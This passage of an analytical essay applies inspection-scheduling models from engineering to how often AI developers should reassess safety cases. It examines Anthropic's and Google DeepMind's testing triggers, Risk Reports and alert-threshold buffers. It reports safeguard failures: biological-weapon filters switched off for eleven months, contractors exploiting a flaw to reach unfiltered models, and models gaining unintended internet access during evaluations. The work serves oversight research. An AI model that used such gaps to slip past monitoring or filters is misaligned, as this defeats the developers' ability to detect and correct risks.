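| 2 weeks, as in a time-horizon evaluation | 26 months |

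Several teams could work in parallel, each starting before the previous one had finished, but the time horizon of the newest models would still grow 1.8-fold during a three-month assessment, so each team's results would be out of date by the time it finished. Once the developer can't shorten the interval any further, the expected loss grows tenfold a year instead of 3.2-fold.

The developer could then rely more on continuous monitoring. An automated check that cost $2,000 instead of $2 million would justify an interval about 32 times shorter, or roughly five days at the starting hazard. But it would find only the problems it measures, just as the partial tests could find a stuck valve but not a leaking one.

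Slower releases would also help. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the best interval would stay longer than a two-week assessment for about four years.

The developer could also widen the margin by restricting the model well before it reaches a dangerous level. With 5.4 months between assessments and one month to complete each, the time horizon could grow 3.4-fold before the next result. If danger depended on the horizon alone, the developer would have to restrict the model when its horizon was less than a third of the dangerous level.

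### A growth rate that is not stable

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's model can handle deterioration that speeds up, provided the owner knows the pattern in advance. AI capabilities keep growing, and their pattern could still be known in advance if they followed a steady exponential trend, but the growth rate has changed.

METR examined the pace of capability progress at Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research.

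Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. Mowshowitz notes that progress in public models alone could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so a schedule based on public models could leave too long between reassessments of the company's own systems.

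Past data cannot show how fast time horizons will grow. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four statistical models fit METR's measurements equally well but give very different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about half that, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

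Suppose a developer plans for a seven-month doubling time and the true one is 3.6 months. After a year, its reassessment interval is 3.0 months instead of 1.7, which adds about 16% to the total cost. After two years, the interval is three times as long as it should be and the extra cost is 70%. Because the cost curve is flat, a wrong growth rate adds relatively little cost at first, so a developer that measures growth at every reassessment has time to correct its estimate. It could also schedule reassessments by a measure that rises faster when development speeds up, such as effective compute, instead of by calendar time.

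### Repairs that bring a different model

The recurrence ends when a reassessment finds that the argument is false, and under the renewal assumption the same schedule then starts again. In the example with a doubling hazard, suppose the reassessment after 11.8 months finds that the argument is false and the developer fixes it. The restarted schedule would put the next reassessment 4.7 months later. But the hazard is now nearly ten times its starting value, so the right interval is 1.5 months.

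Engineers have models for equipment whose technology changes. *A Two-Level Inspection Model With Technological Insertions* (Wang, Carr and colleagues, 2012) covers long-lived assets, such as aircraft and military vehicles, that receive upgraded parts at major inspections. In the model, minor defects arise at a constant rate throughout. Major defects arise at a constant rate between major inspections, but each upgrade can change that rate.

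Wang and colleagues limit the calculation to the asset's planned life, so they don't need to assume an endless series of identical cycles. They choose the intervals one by one with dynamic programming, which accounts for how each decision affects later ones. The resulting schedule is better than one with constant intervals. The model can optimize for cost, downtime or reliability.

For AI, each release would take the place of an upgrade. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months, and the product of hazard and loss jumps 1.8-fold each time, again about tenfold a year. By the square-root rule, the best intervals for the first five models are 5.4, 4.0, 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7 months. Reassessing at each release is enough for the first three models, but from the fourth on, the developer also needs to reassess between releases.

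The model by Wang and colleagues solves the problem of renewal only if someone can estimate how each upgrade changes the failure rate. They say this is challenging and will often depend on the application. An AI developer would need its estimate before release, when it has no experience of the new AI system in use. Wang and colleagues also assume that inspections find every defect they are meant to find.

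### Failures that no test covers

Inspection models assume that engineers know how the equipment can fail. For example, engineers know before they install a shutdown valve that it can stick or leak. A more capable AI model may fail in a way that earlier models could not, so neither the tests nor the estimated hazard rate would account for that kind of failure.

Time horizons are a weak guide to such failures. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A developer that followed progress on software tasks could miss a new ability in another field.

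Suppose, as an invented example, that in addition to the known kinds of failure, the safety argument becomes false at a rate of 0.05 a year for reasons no existing test covers, and that evaluators take two years to discover each such problem. If each year before discovery adds $40 million in losses, the expected loss is 0.05 × 2 × 40, or $4 million a year. This is nearly as much as the $4.5 million expected loss from known failures under the best schedule, although known failures are ten times as frequent. Reassessing more often with the same tests would not reduce the $4 million loss. To reduce it, the developer has to shorten the time to discovery, for instance by paying evaluators to search without a fixed list of tests.

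### Catastrophes and average costs

The square-root rule minimizes the average cost over many cycles of failure and repair. This makes sense for a company with hundreds of valves, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. But an irreversible catastrophe ends the series, so no later cycle can make up for it.

Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% in the first year, 1% in the second and 10% in the third. The chance of avoiding one for all three years is 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. A developer could include the remaining 11% in the cost formula by assigning the catastrophe a cost, but the schedule would then depend mainly on a figure that nobody knows how to set.

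Safety-constrained models instead minimize cost under a cap on the probability of failure. The cap can apply at every moment, as with Vatn's target for safety devices. In the earlier invented example, keeping the hidden fraction at 0.01 required a reassessment every two weeks. The interval is inversely proportional to the hazard, so if the hazard grew tenfold in a year, the interval would fall to a day and a half, which is too short for a full assessment. Under a cap, it can therefore turn out that no schedule makes the system safe enough, in which case the developer must restrict or withdraw it. Models that only choose assessment dates to minimize average cost leave out that option.

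The cap can also apply to a whole period. Suppose a false argument leads to catastrophe at a rate of 1% a year until someone finds the problem, and the developer will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over two years. The argument becomes false at an initial rate of 0.5 a year, and the product of the two rates grows tenfold each year. In the schedule with the fewest reassessments, their frequency is again proportional to the square root of that product. This schedule has about 15 reassessments, at intervals that shrink from six months to 19 days. An evenly spaced schedule would need about 22, one every 34 days, to meet the same cap.

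The developer still has to estimate how quickly a false argument leads to a catastrophe. The required number of reassessments also depends heavily on the cap. Lowering the cap from 1% to 0.1% would require about 150 reassessments in two years, with the last ones two days apart.

### Does the danger grow this fast?

The growth in METR's measurements is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, give or take 10%, then after a year the interval in the example would be 1.5 to 1.9 months long.

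The horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about four months of progress. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR used stronger experts for harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

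A more serious objection is that progress on METR's tasks exaggerates progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap would not change how fast the best interval shrinks. If capability on real work lagged by a factor of 33 but doubled just as often, it would be about 18 months behind. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If real-world danger doubled every 7.2 months, then after a year the interval would fall from 5.4 months to 3.0 instead of 1.7.

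Other evidence also suggests that benchmark scores overstate usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

This evidence is weaker for dangers such as breaking into computer systems. As in METR's tasks, the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, so poor performance on office work would be little reassurance. Naam's comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic and covers only a few months of growth. It justifies doubting a tenfold yearly increase in danger, but not returning to the assumption of a constant hazard.

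Capability is also only part of the hazard. If newer models followed their developers' intentions more reliably or had stronger safeguards, their safety arguments would fail less often. In Keller's formula, the best interval would stay at 5.4 months if the hazard halved each time the loss doubled.

A developer would need evidence of such an improvement before relying on it, and a few clean reassessments would not be enough.

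## Anthropic's schedule: from compute and calendar triggers to periodic risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published rules for the timing of its reassessments since September 2023. They are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company has rewritten the timing rules twice.

| Version | When a full assessment is due |
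|---|---|
| September 2023 | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of other improvements |
| February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus separate analyses of certain new models |

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped the safeguards in place. This required testing often enough to detect when that point was near.

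### A clock that counts computing power

Engineers often schedule inspections by use instead of by date, counting a car's miles or an airplane's landings. Anthropic's compute trigger worked similarly, using effective compute as the measure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective compute has risen fourfold when a new model performs as well on relevant tests as the old one would have with four times the training compute. This can happen when the developer uses four times as much computing power, or twice as much with algorithms that are twice as efficient.

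Tests triggered by a fourfold rise in effective compute come due sooner when progress speeds up, whereas a calendar schedule stays the same until somebody changes it. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of computing power and algorithmic efficiency each growing threefold, which raises effective compute ninefold. If that takes a year, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months. If progress doubled in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the next test would be due after 3.8 months.

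The 2023 version combined the trigger with a safety buffer, which required the tested model to be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that just met this requirement could grow fourfold before its next test and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that level. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

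The compute trigger misses improvements made after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, because Anthropic measured effective compute on pretrained models. Fine-tuning, new tools and better prompts can then make a model much more capable without raising its measured compute. Mileage has the same weakness as a trigger for car inspections, because a car can rust while it is parked. Anthropic therefore added the six-month rule, explaining that it used calendar time because it had no good measure of these later improvements.

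Tests can also stop triggering reassessments when they become too easy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated by August 2026 and no longer detected gains in capability.

Even well-timed tests would give little protection if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly between them. In 2024, Anthropic judged that the lack of precise buffers posed minimal risk because capabilities were growing fairly smoothly. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its safety argument.

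The 2024 version allowed one kind of condition-based scheduling. If a model was just below a dangerous threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could keep the increase below fourfold until stronger safeguards were ready. Alaska Airlines had no comparable rule for a jackscrew that measured close to its limit. But the officer could choose whether to apply the restriction, whereas the Queensland railway's plan shortened the interval automatically.

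### Why three months became six

Anthropic doubled the calendar interval from three months to six in a single step, while the FAA now limits an airline's short-term extensions to 10%. The company explained that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive ones and better methods. This is plausible, because the 2024 version aimed to complete each round of testing and the decision that followed in about a month. Quarterly rounds would therefore take up a third of the year, and half-yearly rounds a sixth.

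In its log of policy changes, Anthropic also reported that it finished its last round of evaluations under the old rule three days after the three-month deadline. The teams had used the extra time to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities. Anthropic said some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

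The delay lengthened the interval by only about 3%. The missing techniques are more worrying, because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe even when the test is on time.

The detection formula for shutdown valves shows how much better the tests must become to justify the longer interval. If tests are T months apart and each independently finds a problem with probability r, the problem stays hidden for T(1/r − 1/2) months on average. With tests every six months that each find 90% of problems, the average is 3.7 months. Tests every three months leave problems hidden for longer than that only if each finds less than about 58% of them.

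| Share of problems found by six-monthly tests | Average hidden time | Share that three-monthly tests must find to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 months | 67% |
| 90% | 3.7 months | 58% |
| 80% | 4.5 months | 50% |
| 70% | 5.6 months | 42% |

Hurried tests that found more than two thirds of problems would therefore be better than perfect tests done half as often. Anthropic gave no detection probabilities with its explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests improved enough.

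The 58% figure understates Anthropic's case for a longer interval, because it assumes that misses are independent. Suppose instead that each kind of test always finds a certain share of problems and never finds the rest, which stay hidden for 18 months. Thorough tests that find 90% every six months would then leave a problem hidden for 4.5 months on average, and three-monthly tests would have to find 82% to match them. These numbers are invented, but the gaps Anthropic disclosed were of this repeating kind.

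A developer can also combine the two schedules. If it ran a quick test halfway between thorough ones, and the quick test independently found half of all problems, the average time a problem stayed hidden would fall from 3.7 months to 2.6. The 2024 version included routine preliminary assessments, which used automated tests to determine whether a comprehensive assessment was due. But these tested for an increase in capability and would not have revealed a broken safeguard.

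### Risk Reports instead of test dates

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its log that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3 of the policy took effect on February 24 and replaced both the compute and calendar triggers with periodic Risk Reports.

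A Risk Report is closer to a full safety argument than a set of capability tests is. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, assessed the company's activities as a whole, including its safeguards, its security and the models it used only internally. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets these terms:

- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A new release does not start a new report.
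- Each report describes the company's models and actions on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly deployed models and certain riskier internal ones.
- When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it publishes a separate analysis.
- If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analyzed, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

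The company also publishes a system card, a document of test results and risk assessments, with each new model. It handles review periods set by law in separate documents.

Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that staff could write a thorough report without including last-minute changes, but this makes the information older. If reports appear every six months with the full 30-day allowance, each report's information is about seven months old when the next one appears. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow almost fourfold in that period. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that a one-month gap between the coverage date and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

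Faster progress also no longer automatically leads to more frequent assessments. At the 81-fold yearly rate in the earlier example, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, while the old trigger required a test after a fourfold rise. Separate analyses can cover the time between scheduled reports, but only if Anthropic judges a model "significantly" more capable or riskier, a threshold the policy doesn't quantify.

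The 30-day limit for internal models has a similar weakness, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic concludes that a model poses greater risks. If staff had already used a new model for two months by then, the analysis could appear three months after they began using it.

### Have the reports appeared on time?

Anthropic has met its deadline so far. It published the second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, less than six months after the policy took effect and the first report came out. The coverage date was July 15, 30 days before publication. The third report is not due until mid-February 2027, so the record is still too short to show how reliably the company will keep to the schedule.

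Anthropic has also published other documents between its periodic reports. In April, it published a risk report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reassessed the risks from automated research and misalignment in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released after the August report. In October, Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it was trying to publish standalone reports on model behavior more often.

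Anthropic appears to have run out of time to finish some work before the August deadline, even with nearly six months between reports. It had asked a Claude model to compare a section of the draft with internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review found the section largely faithful but criticized one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address them in more detail.

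A 24-minute review is short enough to repeat every week, but a Claude model is hardly an independent judge of an argument about Claude models.

Outside reviews took much longer. METR published its first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

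That second opinion came 113 days after the coverage date, long enough for time horizons to double at the recent rate. The policy sets a target of 30 days from receipt for comments in Anthropic's formal external reviews. Applying that target to every Risk Report would make a disagreement about a threshold public while it could still affect decisions about the same models.

### Eleven months without filters

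The August report also disclosed a hidden failure that the February report had missed. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models' answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

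A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of flagged conversations, so routine monitoring could not reveal the problem. The February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it revised its February risk assessment from very low to low.

More frequent reports would not have helped if they had all left out the same platforms, just as repeating a valve test does not reveal a leak the test doesn't check for.

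The failure also exposes a gap in the policy's two event triggers, which cover more capable or riskier models but not broken safeguards. Anthropic generally reports changes in its safeguards in the next Risk Report, so readers learned in August about a problem that had lasted until April. If the 30-day rule had covered safeguard failures, the company would have had to report this one by the end of May.

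In a second incident on the same platforms, some contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider reported it. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, so almost all the exposure came before the company knew. Mowshowitz gives another example of late detection, an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed the access only during a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

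### How much discretion the company should have

Critics object that Anthropic can decide for itself when many of its rules apply. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on. He expects developers to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

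Anthropic has already changed some thresholds, including the one for novel biological and chemical weapons, which it revised in May 2026. That threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report states that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A threshold that changes while models approach it is a poor trigger for inspections, even if the new wording describes the danger better.

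Deciding whether a new model needs a separate analysis leaves room for judgment, as Anthropic's internal Model 2 illustrates. It scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company could reasonably decide against a separate analysis based on the first measure and in favor of one based on the second. Anthropic did include Model 2 in the August report.

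Anthropic argues that fixed rules go out of date. Its most accurate tests change often, and it says it cannot specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model is dangerous. It also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that under flexible standards, developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

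In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

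The case for flexibility is stronger for test methods than for dates. Nobody in 2023 could have designed the right test for a model of 2026, but a company can commit to a testing deadline without knowing which tests it will use. The six-month limit does this. The policy lacks a rule for when to report after three months instead of six. Anthropic could, for example, commit to the shorter interval whenever it measured a specified increase in the pace of progress, while remaining free to change the tests.

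On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. While the pause lasts, releases will rarely trigger a separate analysis, so the schedule depends mainly on the six-month limit and on Anthropic's judgments about its internal models. Outsiders normally cannot test those models, but embedded evaluators, with access like that of employees, could check whether one should have started the 30-day clock. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require such evaluators, and Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has already begun working with some.

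## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds: a margin to cover the time between assessments

Anthropic dropped its fixed safety buffer in 2024, the same year Google DeepMind made a buffer the basis of its own safety policy. Google DeepMind still relies on one but no longer states its size.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The company tests for these capabilities with "early warning evaluations" and acts when a model reaches an alert threshold set below the critical level. Like the repair limit for railway track, the threshold leaves room for further change before the next measurement.

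In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This is reasonable only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, because a jump larger than the buffer would take a model past both levels at once, without warning.

### From fixed intervals to material changes

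| Version | When the company tests |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | After every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| 2.0, February 2025 | At regular intervals of unstated length, and after an exceptional jump in capability |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and after a material rise in capability in later versions |
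| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but a rise counts only if it could also undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk |

In the 2024 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind planned to set each alert at least a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, below the critical level. This minimum buffer was the same size as the interval between tests. A model that was just below the alert at one test could therefore reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to run that test or add safeguards. Anthropic's first policy left slightly more room, with tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and a sixfold buffer.

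If a model reached the alert threshold before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching the critical level without safeguards. Pausing development stops capability from growing, so it can replace part of the buffer, but the pause can begin only after the test results are available.

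Under version 3.1, the company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. When it finishes training a later version of the model, staff compare it with the last one they fully assessed. They look at general benchmarks and characteristics such as the model's size, and may run short versions of the early warning evaluations.

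Comparing each update with the last assessed version, instead of the previous version, prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a 20% rise counts as material and each update adds 10%. No update would ever require an assessment if it were compared only with the previous version, but the second update would be 21% better than the last assessed version and so would require one.

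The alert threshold is still supposed to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. But under version 3.1 nobody knows in advance when that assessment will be, so the company cannot work out the size of the buffer from the calendar alone. Google DeepMind says it "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate.

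### How large the buffer must be

With a fixed interval, the calculation is simple. Suppose the capability of a developer's best model doubles every D months, and one assessment puts it just below the alert threshold. The next assessment starts I months later and takes A months, and the developer needs another M months to put safeguards in place. By then, capability has grown by a factor of 2^((I + A + M)/D). The tests may also have made the model look weaker than it is, by a factor of up to E. To keep the model below the critical level until the safeguards are ready, the developer needs

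alert threshold = critical level × 2^(−(I + A + M)/D) / E

Measured in doublings, the buffer is the growth rate multiplied by the total time, plus an allowance for measurement error:

buffer = (I + A + M)/D + log₂ E

Suppose assessments start every three months, each takes one month, safeguards take two months, and the tests are exact. The buffer must then cover six months of growth. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the recent rate for METR's time horizons, the alert threshold should be about 32% of the critical level. If it doubles every seven months, the threshold should be about 55%. The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

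| Change to the example | Alert threshold, doubling every 3.6 months | Alert threshold, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 55% |
| Assessment takes two weeks | 35% | 58% |
| Assessments every month | 46% | 67% |
| Safeguards ready in advance | 46% | 67% |
| Assessments every six months | 18% | 41% |
| Tests may show only half the model's capability | 16% | 28% |

Faster assessments help little here because they save only two weeks out of six months. Preparing the safeguards in advance helps as much as assessing monthly instead of quarterly, without the cost of eight more assessments a year.

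Measurement error can matter more than all the delays together. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. If tests for a dangerous capability were that uncertain, a developer would have to set the alert threshold at about 6% of the critical level. But a very low threshold can make a developer act earlier than necessary. If a developer allowed for tests showing only half the model's capability, and the tests turned out to be accurate, it would have acted almost ten months before the model reached the critical level.

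The formula also needs a scale on which capability grows at a steady rate. Google DeepMind's alerts depend on measures such as the number of hacking challenges a model solves and on expert judgment, and 32% of a critical level has no clear meaning in those terms. The developer could instead state the buffer in time, setting the alert where experts believe the model is at least six months of progress from the critical level. The experts' forecast would then be the main source of error.

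### How long an assessment takes

The one month in the example is close to the 20 business days that are appropriate for most model evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Many assessments are shorter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, writes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that comparing a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. It says that testing whether a model can overcome the main obstacles to a dangerous task takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results need more investigation.

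The most realistic assessments simulate large parts of an attack, for example by comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who do not. The Frontier Model Forum calls these assessments extremely resource-intensive and suggests that developers may do better to run them periodically than for every model. Developers would then have to rely on an earlier model's results to assess the newest one, so the buffer would need to cover the difference between the two models.

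Outside testers have often had less than a month to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published access times; miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. METR had seven days with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and three weeks for its evaluation of GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. These figures are for access time, and a thorough assessment may need much longer.

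Assessments also tend to take longest when a model is close to a critical level. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1, 2025, before determining whether the model had reached one of these levels, and reported the answer in November. If an assessment took three months instead of one, the alert in the example would have to drop from 32% to 21% of the critical level, or from 55% to 45% if growth were slower.

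### Two alerts in 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. At the time, a model reached the critical level if it could cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by at least 90%. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of the 12 hardest challenges in Google DeepMind's main set, each at the level of an experienced security professional. The company thought that revised versions of the model might reach the critical level over the next few months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

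When an updated version of the model followed in May, the company repeated some of the cyber tests and got roughly the same results. In other areas, it relied on the March results because the earlier version had stayed below the alert thresholds. The buffer let the company concentrate its testing where the model was closest to a critical level.

Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached a second alert threshold, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind had tested the model in full because it was exceptionally different from earlier models. The company could not yet tell whether the model had reached the critical level, so it added safeguards before release, including monitoring for misuse and restrictions on abusive accounts. Because the company acted on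 the alert, the safeguards did not have to wait for the assessment to finish.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that further analysis confirmed Deep Think had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest cyber challenges, which put it above the alert threshold, but none of 13 new challenges that simulate a whole attack. The company concluded that the model was still below the critical level and continued to add safeguards. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes the company as reporting that the next model also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

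The cyber alert could give no further warning once models had passed it, so the company needed a harder test to measure the remaining distance. The 13 new challenges provide limited evidence, because a model able to solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. A test that requires a complete attack may also give little warning. Suppose a challenge has five independent stages and the model gets ten attempts. If it completes each stage 30% of the time, its chance of solving the challenge is about 2%. At 70% per stage, the chance is 84%. A developer could detect this progress earlier by scoring each stage separately, and the Frontier Model Forum mentions such partial credit as a possible source of earlier signals.

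The older scores had also understated what the models could do. The model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think each reported four hard challenges solved, while the Gemini 3 Pro report gives six for the Gemini 2.5 models. The company counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds, so the higher count may come from more attempts.

By the company's assessment, its models spent at least eight months above the cyber alert without reaching the critical level, longer than the six months of growth in the illustration. The company may have set this alert with a larger buffer, or cyber capability may have grown more slowly than METR's time horizons. The company had also redefined the critical level in September 2025, so the two reports use different definitions of it.

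### Moving a threshold after an alert

Under version 3.1, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate".

This can be sensible. An alert that goes off years too early wastes effort, and staff may learn to ignore it. But a developer under pressure to release a model also has a reason to find the threshold too strict. The buffer formula suggests what evidence would justify raising it:

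- measurements showing that this capability is growing more slowly than assumed;
- safeguards that are already in place and have withstood serious attempts to break them;
- more accurate tests, with planted or known capabilities to show what they can detect;
- a harder test, able to recognize the critical level, that shows the model is farther from it than the developer believed.

An absence of incidents is much weaker evidence, as it was for the Alaska Airlines jackscrews. The developer should also check all the quantities together. In the illustration, preparing safeguards in advance would justify raising the threshold from 32% to 46% of the critical level. If capability also began to double every 3 months instead of every 3.6 months, the right threshold would be only 40%.

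The weapons alert shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a revision. Deep Think reached the alert in August 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro did not in November. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on one of the two biology benchmarks that the report compares and about the same on the other, so the different result probably came from the revised framework and assessment methods. Google DeepMind considers the revised framework better matched to real-world harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had redefined its critical levels to identify the threats that most need strict controls.

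The new definition may well be better. It concerns the additional harm expected from attackers who use the model, and the company also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices. The company kept the safeguards in place as a precaution, which limits the damage if the revision was a mistake. A developer could let outsiders check such a change by assessing one model under both the old and new definitions and publishing both results. It could also fix the new threshold before testing its next model, so that the result could not influence the choice of threshold.

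The company currently makes these decisions largely by itself. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk judges the latest version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels, which cover less extreme risks at lower levels of capability. These give the company another reason to act early, even if it later raises an alert threshold.

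### Waiting for a change

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that a jump may be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. This objection also applies to version 3.1, which appeared later. The study also criticizes discretionary wording such as "as appropriate", because it makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A promise that the company "may" test more often has the same problem.

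Testing when models change can avoid the waste and delay of a fixed schedule. Repeating a capability test on an unchanged model mostly gives the same result, and new models can come out between test dates. If the company had tested only every three months from March 25, 2025, Deep Think would have been in use for almost two months before the next round. The Frontier Model Forum recommends earlier and more thorough assessment for large jumps in capability, and lighter assessment for small, predictable improvements.

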